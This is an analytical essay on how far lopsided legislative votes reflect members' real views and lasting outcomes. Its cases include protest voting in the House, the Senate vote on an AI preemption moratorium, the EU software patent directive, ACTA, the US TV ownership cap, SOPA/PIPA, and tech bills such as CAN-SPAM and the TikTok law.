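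The correction changed the rankings of a few members by a lot. In 2021 and 2022, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York and the other progressive Democrats known as the Squad sometimes opposed their party's bills, apparently because the bills did not go far enough. A standard model, which counts a no vote on a Democratic bill as a sign of conservatism, ranked the six between 56th and 187th most liberal in the House. After the correction, they were six of the seven most liberal. In the next Congress, a group of conservative Republicans repeatedly voted against Kevin McCarthy for Speaker, though they presumably did not want the Democrat Hakeem Jeffries instead.

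Protest voting is rare. It was possible on 27.4% of the roll calls studied, and on those Fowler and Lewis estimate an average of three protests among roughly 250 majority-party members. Fewer than 1 in 500 of all the votes members cast were protests. Fowler and Lewis found only two occasions since 1889 when protests changed a result. This is weak evidence that members protest when it is safe, because three votes seldom matter to a party of 250 in a House of 435. They found no evidence that voters reward protest voting, and members who protest more seem to raise less money.

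In the AI vote, Thom Tillis was a majority-party senator who voted no when the rest of his party voted yes, which is the setting in which protest votes occur. His vote may therefore be weak evidence of his view of AI preemption, though nobody has shown that he wanted the moratorium removed. The model covers only the House and assumes that yes votes from a united majority are sincere, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the other 52 Republicans were going along with a result they disliked.

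### Which votes carry over to later ones

A vote best predicts a member's later vote when the member could have changed the result, the text was nearly the same, and the president and constituents had not changed. Few votes meet all those conditions. On the AI moratorium, the commitments that Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Paul and Collins made while the count was close come nearest. But Blackburn changed her position within two days, which shows that such commitments can depend on the wording.

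Symbolic votes are good evidence about members far from the cutting point. All 42 Democratic caucus members who voted against repeal in 2015 did so again in 2017, and so did Collins. Symbolic votes are much weaker evidence about members near the cutting point, who decide whether a bill passes. In 2015 the threat of a veto let reluctant Republicans satisfy voters who wanted repeal without answering for its effects. Such votes tend to overstate support for the side that a member's voters or party reward.

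A symbolic vote against those pressures deserves more weight. Collins and Kirk gained little in 2015 by opposing a bill that most of their party's voters wanted and that could not become law. Collins opposed it again when it could become law. By the same reasoning, a vote to keep the AI ban from a Republican seeking re-election would have deserved more weight than the vote of any of the 48 who joined the majority. Tillis, the only Republican who voted to keep it, was retiring.

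Some lopsided symbolic votes reflect lasting positions. During the 2015 debate over repealing the Affordable Care Act, 90 senators voted to remove a clause that would have revived a tax on expensive employer health plans, which employers and trade unions both disliked. According to Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, the next draft from Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, restored the clause within minutes, and the Senate removed it again by voice vote. Congress abolished the tax in December 2019. The position lasted because groups important to both parties kept opposing the tax.

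The Senate rejected Heller's amendment of 26 July 2017 by 10 to 90, although senators were divided on the policies in it. The amendment had no legal force and urged the Senate both to protect people on Medicaid and to repeal the Affordable Care Act. On the same day, the Senate split 48 to 52 on a Democratic motion to protect Medicaid benefits and 45 to 55 on repeal itself. Senators who disagreed about both halves of the amendment could vote together against the combination.

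## Did industry proposals come back after lopsided defeats?

Opposing camps have joined to defeat a proposal in Europe too. On 6 July 2005 the European Parliament rejected a proposed directive on software patents by 648 votes to 14, with 18 abstentions. A directive is an EU law that member states must write into national law. Large software companies had lobbied hard for the proposal and free-software developers had campaigned against it, but by the day of the vote hardly anyone in either camp wanted it to pass. Enough time has passed since this and three comparable defeats to see what the losing companies did next.

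### Software patents in Europe

The European Patent Convention of 1973 bars patents on computer programs "as such". According to *Patents directive killed by European Parliament*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, national offices and the European Patent Office (EPO) came to interpret those words differently, and the EPO became rather liberal about granting software-related patents. In 2002 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a directive to make the offices' practices consistent. It would have allowed patents on "computer-implemented inventions" but not on pure software.

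Parliament amended the draft in 2003 to narrow what companies could patent. The Council, where national ministers vote, dropped most of those changes, and the Commission refused to restart the process. Parliament then had to consider the ministers' text at second reading, when amending or rejecting a bill takes a majority of all members, including those absent. If neither an amendment nor a rejection gets that majority, the ministers' text becomes law.

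FFII's *European Parliament says No to software patents* (2005), written by campaigners against the directive, reports that 680 of Parliament's 729 members voted. Amending or rejecting the bill required an absolute majority of all members, or 365 votes. Michel Rocard, the French Socialist who steered the bill through Parliament, said members were split fifty-fifty, according to the European Parliament's *Patent law* (2005). An even split among the 680 would have given each side 340 votes, 25 too few to amend or reject the bill.

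Opponents therefore risked seeing the ministers' text become law across the EU. The companies also faced a risk, because Rocard's figure of half was only an estimate, and a swing of 25 votes would have sent a narrower bill into negotiations with the ministers. A narrow law could have been worse for them than no law, since the EPO was already granting the patents they wanted. Rocard said all the political groups chose to reject the text rather than risk a result they could not accept. EICTA, a trade association for large technology companies, welcomed the rejection.

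By Rocard's numbers, neither European camp could have rejected the directive alone. Opponents of the AI moratorium, however, probably had a majority before the other 48 Republicans joined them.

In *Patenting software in EU remains divisive*, a news report from the time, Rocard also attributes the size of the majority to Parliament's wish to send the member states and the Commission a signal: "don't keep treating parliament in this way". Some of the 648 may have cared more about that than about patents. Under either explanation, the vote count is a poor guide to how many members opposed software patents.

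The Commission has not proposed another directive since the defeat. The day before the vote, Commissioner Joaquín Almunia told members that it would not do so if they rejected this one, Pinsent Masons reported.

The companies still kept most of what they wanted, because the EPO is not an EU body and the vote did not change its practice. The EPO refuses a claim to a program by itself but can grant a patent when the program has a technical effect beyond the normal running of a computer. In 2008 the office's president asked its highest board to clarify the limits, but the board declined in 2010 because it found no real conflict in the earlier rulings. In 2021 the same board applied the existing approach to computer simulations.

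The directive also aimed for uniformity, which took longer to achieve. After the vote, several members of Parliament said software patents should be settled through the Community Patent, a single EU-wide patent that the Commission had proposed in 2000. After years of argument about languages and courts, governments agreed on a version of it in 2012 and signed a treaty for a Unified Patent Court in 2013. The court opened in June 2023. Its rulings cover 18 countries at once, but it still applies the exclusion of programs "as such". This is a weak example of a comeback, because the plan was older than the directive and many of its backers cared little about software.

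### ACTA and the Copyright Directive

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was a treaty between the EU, the United States, Japan and several other countries. It set common standards for enforcing trade marks and copyright at borders, in courts and online. The EU and 22 of its member states had signed it by early February 2012. Business groups urged the European Parliament to approve it. JETRO (2012), the Japanese government's trade agency, lists a letter to members from the employers' federation BusinessEurope and a joint statement by 22 industry associations. Opponents sent Parliament a petition with more than two million signatures and held street protests in many European cities.

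On 4 July 2012, the European Parliament rejected ACTA by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions, according to its press release, reproduced by Statewatch. Whether the vote was lopsided depends on how abstentions are treated. The share opposing the treaty was 92% if they are excluded, but it falls to 70%, short of nine in ten, if they are included.

Many of the members who abstained did not oppose the treaty. The Commission had asked the EU's Court of Justice whether ACTA respected fundamental rights, and some members wanted to wait for the answer. The European publishers' federation (FEP) also wanted to wait, according to its notice *European Parliament rejects the ACTA Treaty*. Parliament refused to delay the vote, and many of the members who had wanted a delay then abstained.

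An earlier committee vote gives a better idea of the real division. A few weeks before the plenary session, Parliament's international trade committee recommended rejection by 19 votes to 12, or 61%, as the intellectual property blog The IPKat (2012) reported. Committees are not exact samples of the whole Parliament, and four others also advised against the treaty, according to Jasserand (2012), in *European Parliament*. Still, 61% is much closer to 70% than to 92%.

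Scoop's *European Parliament Rejects ACTA* (2012) notes that members could not amend ACTA, only approve or reject it. Anyone who liked its purpose but disliked its wording therefore had to approve the whole treaty, reject it or abstain. David Martin, the British Labour member who led the work on the treaty, recommended rejection because he thought it too vague and a possible danger to civil liberties. In the same statement he said that the EU needed to find other ways to protect intellectual property. Parliament's president said that the vote was not against intellectual property. Rejection satisfied the treaty's critics and also let members who favoured stronger enforcement drop an unpopular text without giving up the aim.

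ACTA itself never took effect anywhere. It needed six ratifications and only Japan ratified it.

Part of its aim returned in September 2016, when the Commission proposed a new copyright directive. Record companies, film producers and publishers supported it, and internet platforms and digital rights groups opposed it. The most disputed article makes large platforms that host users' uploads liable for copyright infringement unless they make their best efforts to buy licences and block works that rights holders have identified.

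Parliament's votes on this directive were never lopsided. In July 2018, members voted 318 to 278 against opening negotiations on the committee's draft. They approved an amended draft 438 to 226 that September, and the final text 348 to 274, with 36 abstentions, in March 2019. Just before the final vote, members had decided 317 to 312 not to vote on separate amendments. Several members then said they had pressed the wrong button, and their intended votes would have reversed the result, but such corrections do not change the outcome.

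The directive covers much less ground than ACTA, with nothing on counterfeit goods or border checks, but it goes further on online copyright. ACTA mostly called for governments to promote cooperation between internet companies and rights holders, while the directive puts a legal duty on the platforms. Part of ACTA's aim therefore came back within seven years in a stronger form.

Parliament later tightened copyright enforcement online, despite the 478 to 39 vote in 2012. Martin's remark on the day of that vote was a better guide than the vote itself. The 2012 vote and the later one are not strictly comparable, because voters elected a new Parliament in 2014.

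### The limit on television ownership

The United States limits the share of households that one company's television stations can together reach. Congress set the limit at 35% in 1996. On 2 June 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, voted 3 to 2 to raise it to 45%. The change mattered most to Viacom, the owner of CBS, and News Corporation, the owner of Fox, because mergers had already taken both past 35%.

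The industry was divided. Smaller station owners wanted to keep the old 35% limit as protection against the big networks, and their allies ranged from the National Rifle Association to the National Organization for Women. David Obey, a Wisconsin Democrat, added a clause to an annual spending bill that would have stopped the FCC from spending money to license any company above that limit. On 23 July 2003 the House passed the bill by 400 to 21, despite a veto threat from the White House.

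The House voted on the television ownership limit as part of a bill that funded the Commerce, Justice and State departments. Newspapers reported the result as a rebuke to the FCC, as the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Restore Media Ownership Cap* did in its first line. In statements printed in the Congressional Record just before the tally, several members discuss weather research, police grants, gun records and abortion in federal prisons, but none mentions the ownership limit.

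The 21 no votes are just as hard to interpret. Billy Tauzin of Louisiana, who chaired the committee that oversees the FCC, championed the looser limit and voted no. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland also voted no, explaining that the bill cut too much from federal science agencies, two of which employed many of his constituents.

The House held no recorded floor vote on Obey's clause. According to AP, Republican leaders lacked the support to remove it and did not want a roll call that would show how strong the FCC's opponents were, so they did not try. They planned to drop the clause later, when negotiators from the two chambers wrote the final bill.

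Other votes suggest how the division really looked:

| Vote in 2003 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| House Appropriations Committee, July | Restore the 35% limit | 40 to 25 in favour |
| House floor, July | Block all of the FCC's new ownership rules | 174 to 254, so it failed |
| House floor, July | Pass the whole spending bill | 400 to 21 in favour |
| Senate floor, September | Cancel all of the FCC's new ownership rules | 55 to 40 in favour |

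The committee vote, reported in PBS NewsHour's *Congress Moves to Overturn New Media Ownership Rules* (2003), was the only one of the four votes on the 35% limit alone, and 62% voted to restore it. The failed amendment, by Maurice Hinchey of New York (Voteview roll-call database, *108th Congress > House > Vote 405*, 2003), also covered rules on owning newspapers and stations in the same city, so some of its opponents probably favoured the 35% limit. The Senate's resolution was equally broad, and House leaders had no plans to take it up.

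After the 400 to 21 vote, forecasts differed on whether the 35% limit would become law. Analysts at the brokerage Legg Mason Wood Walker said their best guess was that Congress would enact it. A spokesman for the Republican majority on the House Appropriations Committee thought a Republican Congress was unlikely to send a Republican president a bill he would veto.

The spokesman was closer to right. The Senate's appropriators adopted the same language as the House, and their chairman, Ted Stevens of Alaska, refused to remove it. On 24 November, four months after the House vote, Stevens and the White House settled on a cap of 39%. The Los Angeles Times' *Deal on TV Cap Fractures Coalition* reported that Fox's stations reached 38% of viewers and CBS's reached 39%, so neither had to sell stations. Rupert Murdoch, who ran News Corporation, said in Next TV's *Feds' Deal Sets Station Cap at 39%*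 that the number "suits us just fine".

The compromise also benefited the smaller broadcasters. Obey's clause would have expired with the fiscal year, as TVWeek pointed out, but the 39% limit was permanent law. Stevens argued that the new limit would also be harder to challenge in court, because opponents would have to contest an act of Congress and not just an FCC rule. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the strongest supporter of the 35% limit, accepted the compromise.

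Tom Daschle, the Senate Democratic leader, and the Republican John McCain objected, and Democrats briefly held up the final package in January 2004. Next TV's *New Ownership Cap Fits Fox, CBS Perfectly* reports that they gave way when parts of the government were about to run out of money. The networks had asked for ten more percentage points and got four, which was what they needed to keep the stations they owned.

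### The limit returns to dispute

The 39% limit lasted for more than twenty years, but the broadcasters' association eventually changed sides. The FCC, now chaired by the Republican Brendan Carr, reopened the question in June 2025. That August, NAB (2025) told the FCC that the limit unfairly prevented station owners from competing with streaming and technology companies, and cited a nearly 43% fall in revenues between 2000 and 2024. On 6 August 2026, the FCC voted 2 to 1 to abolish the limit.

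From 11 January 2027 the FCC will judge each large merger separately. One expert warned in *FCC Killed the Broadcast TV Ownership Cap* (Manfredi, 2026) that this would let Carr shake down broadcasters. Supporters of the change answer that the FCC can still refuse a merger that harms the public.

Whether the FCC may do this depends on the wording of the 2004 law, which told the agency to "modify its rules" to set the limit at 39%. In the Federal Register (2026), the FCC argues that the power to modify rules includes the power to change them again later. It cites a federal appeals court that described the earlier 35% limit as only the starting point for further review.

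Opponents reply that Congress chose the number and only Congress can change it. The American Television Alliance (2025), a coalition of cable and satellite companies, makes this argument, as does Anna Gomez, the commissioner who voted no. In her statement for the FCC (2026), Gomez named two Republicans who agree with her, former commissioner Mike O'Rielly and Tom DeLay, the House majority leader at the time of the compromise.

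The opponents seem to have the stronger argument on one point. The court's remark was about the 1996 law, which required the FCC to review the limit regularly. In 2004, as S&P Global notes, Congress removed the limit from those reviews. A court could still interpret "modify" the way the FCC does.

*As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion* (Jacobson, 2026) reported that in late November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, received a petition against the repeal and a request to suspend it. The American Television Alliance and NCTA, the cable industry's trade association, sued in the appeals court in Washington. The outcome is still open, but the threat to the 2004 compromise came from the regulator and the smaller broadcasters' association, whereas Stevens had expected lawsuits by the networks.

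### SOPA, PIPA and site-blocking

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and its Senate counterpart, the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), never reached a floor vote, so there is no vote count for their defeat. Both would have let the US government ask courts to make internet providers block foreign piracy sites, and to make search engines, payment companies and advertisers stop dealing with those sites. Film studios, record companies and the US Chamber of Commerce supported the bills. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved PIPA in May 2011 without dissent.

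On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia closed its English-language site for a day in protest against SOPA and PIPA, and thousands of other sites joined it. Google put a black bar over its logo and collected millions of signatures. The news organisation ProPublica, which kept a public list of members' positions, counted 80 supporters and 31 opponents before the protest, and 65 supporters and 101 opponents a day later. Even if all 15 lost supporters became opponents, 55 of the 70 new opponents had not taken a public position before. Two days after the protest, Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, postponed a vote on PIPA, and the House sponsor shelved SOPA.

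A roll call that week would probably have been very one-sided, and would have included many members who had just decided or had kept quiet until it was safe to speak. Reid avoided it by not calling the vote. If leaders usually do this when sponsors desert a bill, lists of lopsided defeats will omit many of the proposals that collapsed most completely.

The first part of SOPA to return was a section that would have made large-scale illegal streaming a felony. In December 2020, Congress enacted a narrower version, written by Thom Tillis, that targeted commercial services, not their viewers. It passed as part of a huge year-end spending package, so it did not need its own majority in either chamber.

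Site-blocking took longer to return. Van der Sar, in *Rep. Issa Files Competing U.S. Pirate Site Blocking Bill*, writes that it was off the table from 2012 until January 2025, when Zoe Lofgren of California introduced a new bill. A group of senators released their own draft in the summer of 2025, and in September 2026 Lofgren and Tillis merged their efforts in the DEFEND IP Act. Marsha Blackburn, who brought down the AI moratorium, is also a sponsor, joining Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep it.

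Lofgren and Darrell Issa, a California Republican who introduced a competing site-blocking bill less than two weeks before hers, had both been among SOPA's leading opponents in the House. Neither had necessarily changed their mind about SOPA. In Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026), the sponsors say earlier attempts failed because they lacked due process, threatened free speech and gave overly broad powers. Their bill requires a US court to approve every blocking order and lets internet providers choose the least intrusive way to comply.

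Both bills would let copyright owners get orders against internet providers and large DNS resolvers, the services that translate a site's name into its numerical address. Issa's bill also covers virtual private networks, which hide a user's location and can get around a block, but the DEFEND IP Act exempts them, according to Van der Sar's *Unified U.S. Site Blocking Bill Targets ISPs and DNS Resolvers*.

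The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that fought SOPA, opposes both. Mullin (2026), in *Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs*, calls site-blocking a deeply flawed concept that would undermine basic internet infrastructure. Trendacosta (2026), in *Site-Blocking Will Not Defend IP, No Matter the Bill's Name*, also rejects the sponsors' improved version. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. The copyright industry has made real progress by getting two of SOPA's best-known opponents to sponsor site-blocking, but after nearly fifteen years it still has no site-blocking law.

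### The four cases side by side

Where there is a closer measure of members' views, it is much less one-sided than the final tally.

| Defeat | Final tally | Closer measure of the split | Years until the aim returned | Route | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software patent directive, 2005 | 648 to 14 | About half, by Rocard's estimate | None for the patents, 18 for a common court | Patent office practice, then a separate treaty | No directive, but the EPO still grants the patents |
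| ACTA, 2012 | 478 to 39, with 165 abstentions | 19 to 12 in committee | 4 to a proposal, 7 to a law | A new EU directive | Partly achieved, by 348 to 274 |
| Looser television limit, 2003 | 400 to 21, on a whole spending bill | 40 to 25 in committee | Under 1 for a limit of 39%, 23 for repeal | A spending package, then the regulator | Repeal due in January 2027, with lawsuits pending |
| SOPA and PIPA, 2012 | No floor vote | None | 9 for streaming penalties, 13 for site-blocking | A spending package, then new bills | Streaming law enacted, site-blocking not |

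The industries got most of what they recovered without winning a separate vote on the same question. The EPO and the FCC acted without such a vote, and the 39% limit and the streaming law were clauses in spending packages. The Copyright Directive did face a separate vote and won 56% of the votes cast for or against it.

The four cases in the table are famous ones, not a random sample. People remember them partly because the issues remained active, while a proposal whose backers gave up after a heavy defeat leaves little to write about. The table therefore doesn't show that industry aims always return. The dates also depend on how broadly one defines the aim. If only the original text counts, none of the four came back. Only the software patent vote was clearly a lopsided vote on the proposal itself.

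## Did near-unanimous approval of technology bills lead to lasting law?

On 16 September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on the electricity costs of data centres. Two weeks later 43 senators blocked it. Other technology bills that won by similar margins became law within weeks. The size of the first majority seems to have mattered less than whether the other chamber wanted to act.

### Data centre electricity costs

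Data centres need new power lines and substations, and utilities can spread the cost over every customer's bill. The Ratepayer Protection Act would make state regulators consider a federal standard under which data centres pay for the grid upgrades they cause. Regulators would have to start within a year and finish within two, but could then reject the standard. Gold (2026) points out in *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs* that current law doesn't let Congress force state regulators to follow federal standards when they set electricity rates.

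Narrowing the bill's scope helped it win support. It originally covered any very large user of power. According to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026), the House Energy and Commerce Committee limited it to data centres, and the American Iron and Steel Institute and other groups of large users then dropped their objections. The committee approved the bill 52 to 0. In the full House, only Summer Lee, Rashida Tlaib and Delia Ramirez, all Democrats, voted against it.

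The Senate needed 60 votes to take up the bill and got 57, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). All 53 Republicans and four Democrats voted yes, so 43 of the 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed taking up a bill that nearly every House Democrat had just supported.

Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and a "hollow messaging bill", and said Democrats wanted to require data centres to cover their own costs. John Thune, the Republican leader, said Democrats wanted to deny Republicans a win in an election year. Both claims could be true. Jon Husted of Ohio, who led the Senate effort, was in one of the closest races in the country.

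The rules of the two chambers explain much of the difference. House leaders brought up the bill under suspension, so Democrats could not amend it on the floor. Together they had enough votes to deny it the two-thirds majority it needed, but Republicans could then have brought it back under ordinary rules and passed it with a simple majority. Voting no would have looked like support for higher electricity bills and gained at most a delay. In the Senate, 41 members could block the bill and demand a stronger one. House Democrats may sincerely have thought a weak bill better than none, but their votes didn't show how the party would act once it could bargain.

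Gold writes that some House Republicans pointed to this bill, which has nothing to do with AI safety, when reporters asked how they would respond to new concerns about AI safety. Allison Clements, a former federal energy regulator, told Roll Call that the bill usefully expressed bipartisan support for what states were already doing, but that its direct effect would be more limited.

### Email searches without a warrant

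The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 let investigators obtain emails more than 180 days old from a provider without a warrant. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant. The Email Privacy Act would have added that requirement to the statute. The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill 28 to 0, according to IAPP's *The Email Privacy Act*, and the House passed it 419 to 0 on 27 April 2016.

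The House bill was already a compromise. Its supporters had given up a requirement, described in EPIC's *House Passes Narrow ECPA Update* (2016), that the government tell users about most searches of their email. The Reuters report in Fortune, *Email Privacy Bill Unanimously Passes U.S. House* (2016), said the bill's prospects in the Senate were unclear but the vote was likely to pressure senators.

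The pressure was not enough to pass the Email Privacy Act. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which investigates financial fraud, cannot get criminal warrants and relies on subpoenas. The SEC's enforcement director said the bill would create "a dangerous digital shelter for fraudsters", according to Techdirt's *SEC And Chuck Grassley Still Trying To Stop Email Privacy Act* (2016). Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, also raised concerns on behalf of law enforcement.

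Senators could weaken the bill without opposing warrants outright. The Century Foundation's *House Passes Bill to End Warrantless Email Surveillance* describes one proposed amendment that would have let investigators demand browsing records with a subpoena and forbid companies to disclose the demand. Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, sought an exception for civil agencies such as the SEC. These amendments broke up the coalition of technology companies and privacy groups behind the bill. The bill's Senate sponsors, Patrick Leahy and Mike Lee, withdrew it because they feared the amended version would leave email less private than before, according to Hunton's *House of Representatives Passes Email Privacy Act*.

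The House passed the Email Privacy Act again on 6 February 2017, without dissent (Next TV, *House Passes Email Privacy Act*). It never became law, but that mattered less because after *Warshak* the large email providers generally insisted on warrants anyway.

The House vote probably reflected real agreement on the principle that police need a warrant to read email. But a few determined opponents with a friendly committee could stop a bill that 419 members supported but few cared about intensely.

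### Children's safety online

The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 on 30 July 2024, together with a children's privacy bill, but the legislation stalled in the House. Mike Lee of Utah, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Wyden of Oregon voted no. The bill's central provision, a duty of care, would have required platforms to take reasonable steps in designing their products to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders and compulsive use.

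Marsha Blackburn, who later brought down the AI moratorium, wrote the bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Microsoft, Snap and X supported it, while NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, opposed it. Civil liberties groups feared that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid lawsuits, and some Republicans feared that regulators would use the duty of care against conservative views.

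House leaders shared some of these worries. A House committee approved a changed version in September 2024, but Speaker Mike Johnson would not bring it to the floor, even after the sponsors revised the text in December to answer objections about speech. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025.

Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced the Kids Online Safety Act in May 2025, with Thune and Schumer as cosponsors. In December 2025, House Republicans proposed a bill of the same name that left out the duty of care and would have overridden state laws on the same subject. Many supporters of the Senate bill considered the House version worse than no federal law. The Senate's earlier 91 to 3 vote showed support for one particular text, but by December the chambers disagreed about both what platforms should have to do and whether states could demand more.

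### How Congress overrode state spam laws by 97 to 0

In 2003 the Senate voted 97 to 0 for the CAN-SPAM Act, which overrode most state laws on commercial email. The act is the best evidence that a bill preempting state law can win near-unanimous approval when it also sets a federal standard.

Unsolicited advertising made up more than half of all email at the time, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Passes Antispam Legislation* (2003). The firm counted 36 states with their own anti-spam statutes, and PBS NewsHour (2003) counted 37. California's new law, due to take effect on 1 January 2004, was among the strictest. It would require marketers to get a recipient's permission before sending advertising, a rule known as opt-in, and would let recipients sue for up to $1,000 a message.

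Conrad Burns, a Montana Republican, and Wyden wrote a federal bill that let companies email strangers without permission as long as they provided a working way to opt out and honoured each request. The bill also banned false sender information and misleading subject lines. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and internet providers could enforce it, but ordinary recipients could not sue.

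The CAN-SPAM Act's preemption clause overrode state statutes that specifically regulated commercial email, except where they prohibited falsehood or deception. Unlike floor preemption, which lets states set stricter rules, it replaced stricter state rules with a weaker federal one. California kept the power to punish fraudulent email but lost its opt-in rule before it took effect.

Congress moved quickly once the main disputes were settled:

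| Date | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2003 | Senate Commerce Committee reports the bill | |
| 22 October | Senate passes it | 97 to 0 |
| 22 November | House passes an amended version | 392 to 5 |
| 25 November | Senate accepts it with technical changes | No roll call |
| 8 December | House gives final approval | No roll call |
| 16 December | President George W. Bush signs it | |

The Senate voted unanimously after months of bargaining. According to Internet News' *Senate Anti-Spam Bill Ups Ante for House Action*, senators had introduced several competing proposals that year, and the sponsors merged them into the Burns-Wyden bill. As a result, the bill directed the FTC to plan a do-not-email registry modelled on the popular do-not-call list. On the night of the Senate vote, the White House indicated that Bush would sign an anti-spam bill.

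The National Association of Attorneys General objected that the bill had "so many loopholes, exceptions, and high standards of proof" that it offered consumers little protection, according to a House committee page archived by the University of North Texas. Only five House members voted no. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Mike Honda of California, did so because they preferred their state's law, Datamation reported.

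State attorneys general also opposed the AI moratorium in 2025, so their opposition can't by itself explain why one measure won 97 to 0 and the other lost 99 to 1. A more convincing explanation is that senators who voted for the spam bill could tell constituents that Congress had made spamming illegal, even if the federal rule was weaker than their state's. A vote for the moratorium would have left them only state laws that nobody could enforce to point to. Wyden, for example, cowrote the 2003 bill but voted with every other Democrat in 2025 to remove the moratorium.

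The 97 to 0 vote was on the whole bill, so it doesn't show how many senators wanted to override state law. Some probably disliked the preemption clause but accepted it to get a popular bill passed. The vote does show that preemption can pass easily when opposing it means voting against consumer protection.

The comparison with AI is also limited. In 2003 Congress had a narrow subject, dozens of state laws to learn from and a technology that nearly everyone used and found annoying, so it could put an acceptable standard in a short bill. Members agree much less on what a federal AI standard should contain.

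The CAN-SPAM Act remains the main federal law on commercial email, and the FTC kept its rules under the act unchanged after a review that ended in 2019. The FTC did not create the do-not-email registry because, as it told Congress in 2004, spammers would probably use it as a list of working addresses. Courts have disagreed about how much state law the act leaves in force. In 2009 a federal appeals court read the act's exception for state laws against deception narrowly and rejected a claim under Washington State's email law, while a California court read the exception more broadly in 2011.

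The CAN-SPAM Act has lasted more than twenty years, but it did not stop spam. Most estimates put spam at more than 80% of email by 2009, and better filters probably did more for users than the law did. The act did succeed for legitimate marketers, because it spared them an opt-in rule in California and gave them a single national rule.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April 2025, and it became law three weeks later. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

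Ted Cruz, who sponsored the AI moratorium, wrote the bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. The Senate had passed it in February by unanimous consent, with no roll call. After the House vote, the bill needed only the president's signature, which he had already promised. The 409 to 2 tally therefore added little information about whether the bill would become law.

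The two no votes came from Republicans Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Eric Burlison of Missouri. Massie warned that people would abuse the law. Digital rights groups argued that the 48-hour deadline would push platforms to delete lawful images without checking them, and that the act had too few penalties for false requests.

Prosecutors could use the criminal provisions immediately, but platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, a requirement the FTC enforces. It is too soon after that deadline to judge whether platforms comply or whether the critics were right about wrongful removals.

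### The TikTok law and the year without enforcement

The TikTok law of 2024 passed with just short of nine in ten votes. It required ByteDance, the video app's Chinese owner, to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to US app stores and hosting services. A House committee approved the first version 50 to 0, and the full House passed it 352 to 65, or 84%, on 13 March 2024.

The Senate did not take up the House's TikTok bill. In April the House attached a version with a longer deadline to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The House approved the part containing the TikTok provisions by 360 to 58, and the Senate approved the whole package in one vote, 79 to 18. Joe Biden signed it the next day.

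ByteDance sued, and on 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It took effect two days later. Donald Trump had tried to ban TikTok in his first term but now wanted to save it. On 20 January he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The statute allowed the president one extension of up to 90 days, only if he certified that a sale was well advanced. Trump issued further orders in April, June and September, and the attorney general assured companies such as Apple and Google that they would face no penalties.

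A sale closed on 22 January 2026, a year and three days after the deadline. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, each took 15% of a new American company. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the law's 20% limit on ownership by a foreign adversary. The law also forbids cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm that recommends videos. The new company licenses ByteDance's algorithm, and critics doubt that this arrangement complies with the law.

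The law did lead to a change in TikTok's ownership, but ByteDance and the president largely decided when and on what terms. Very few of the 360 House members and 79 senators who voted for the law tried to make the president enforce its deadline. Voting for a law commits members to much less than voting to punish a president who ignores it. Many Republicans were reluctant to confront Trump, and many members of both parties knew that a ban would anger millions of users.

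### How often wide support becomes law

Leaving aside the TikTok law, whose margins were too small, these cases give five lopsided votes on the floor:

| Bill | Lopsided vote | Had the other chamber already passed it? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN-SPAM Act, 2003 | Senate, 97 to 0 | No | Law within two months |
| Email Privacy Act, 2016 | House, 419 to 0 | No | Died in a Senate committee |
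| Kids Online Safety Act, 2024 | Senate, 91 to 3 | No | Expired without a House floor vote |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | House, 409 to 2 | Yes | Law within three weeks |
| Ratepayer Protection Act, 2026 | House, 417 to 3 | No | Blocked in the Senate, 57 to 43 |

Only one of the four bills that still needed the other chamber's approval became law. Four well-known cases are far too few to give a rate, but data on more measures suggest that the result isn't unusual. In 2023 and 2024, the House passed 672 of the measures it first took up under suspension, all by voice vote or with at least two-thirds in favour. That Congress enacted 274 public laws, so at most 41% of the 672 measures could have become law.

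The true share must be lower, because some of the 274 laws reached the floor by other routes. But some of the 672 measures were resolutions never meant to become law, and leaders put the text of others into larger bills that became law. The calculation gives a rough ceiling for measures enacted under their own names. It covers every subject, and technology bills may do better or worse than average.

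Most laws have support from both parties, but this doesn't show that most broadly supported bills become law. LegBranch's *Congress May Be More Bipartisan Than You Think* reports that, on average, fewer than 15% of laws passed the House against the wishes of most of the minority party. For landmark laws the figure was about 30%. These figures cover only enacted laws. To estimate a bill's chances after a lopsided vote, a forecaster needs the share of broadly supported bills that become law.

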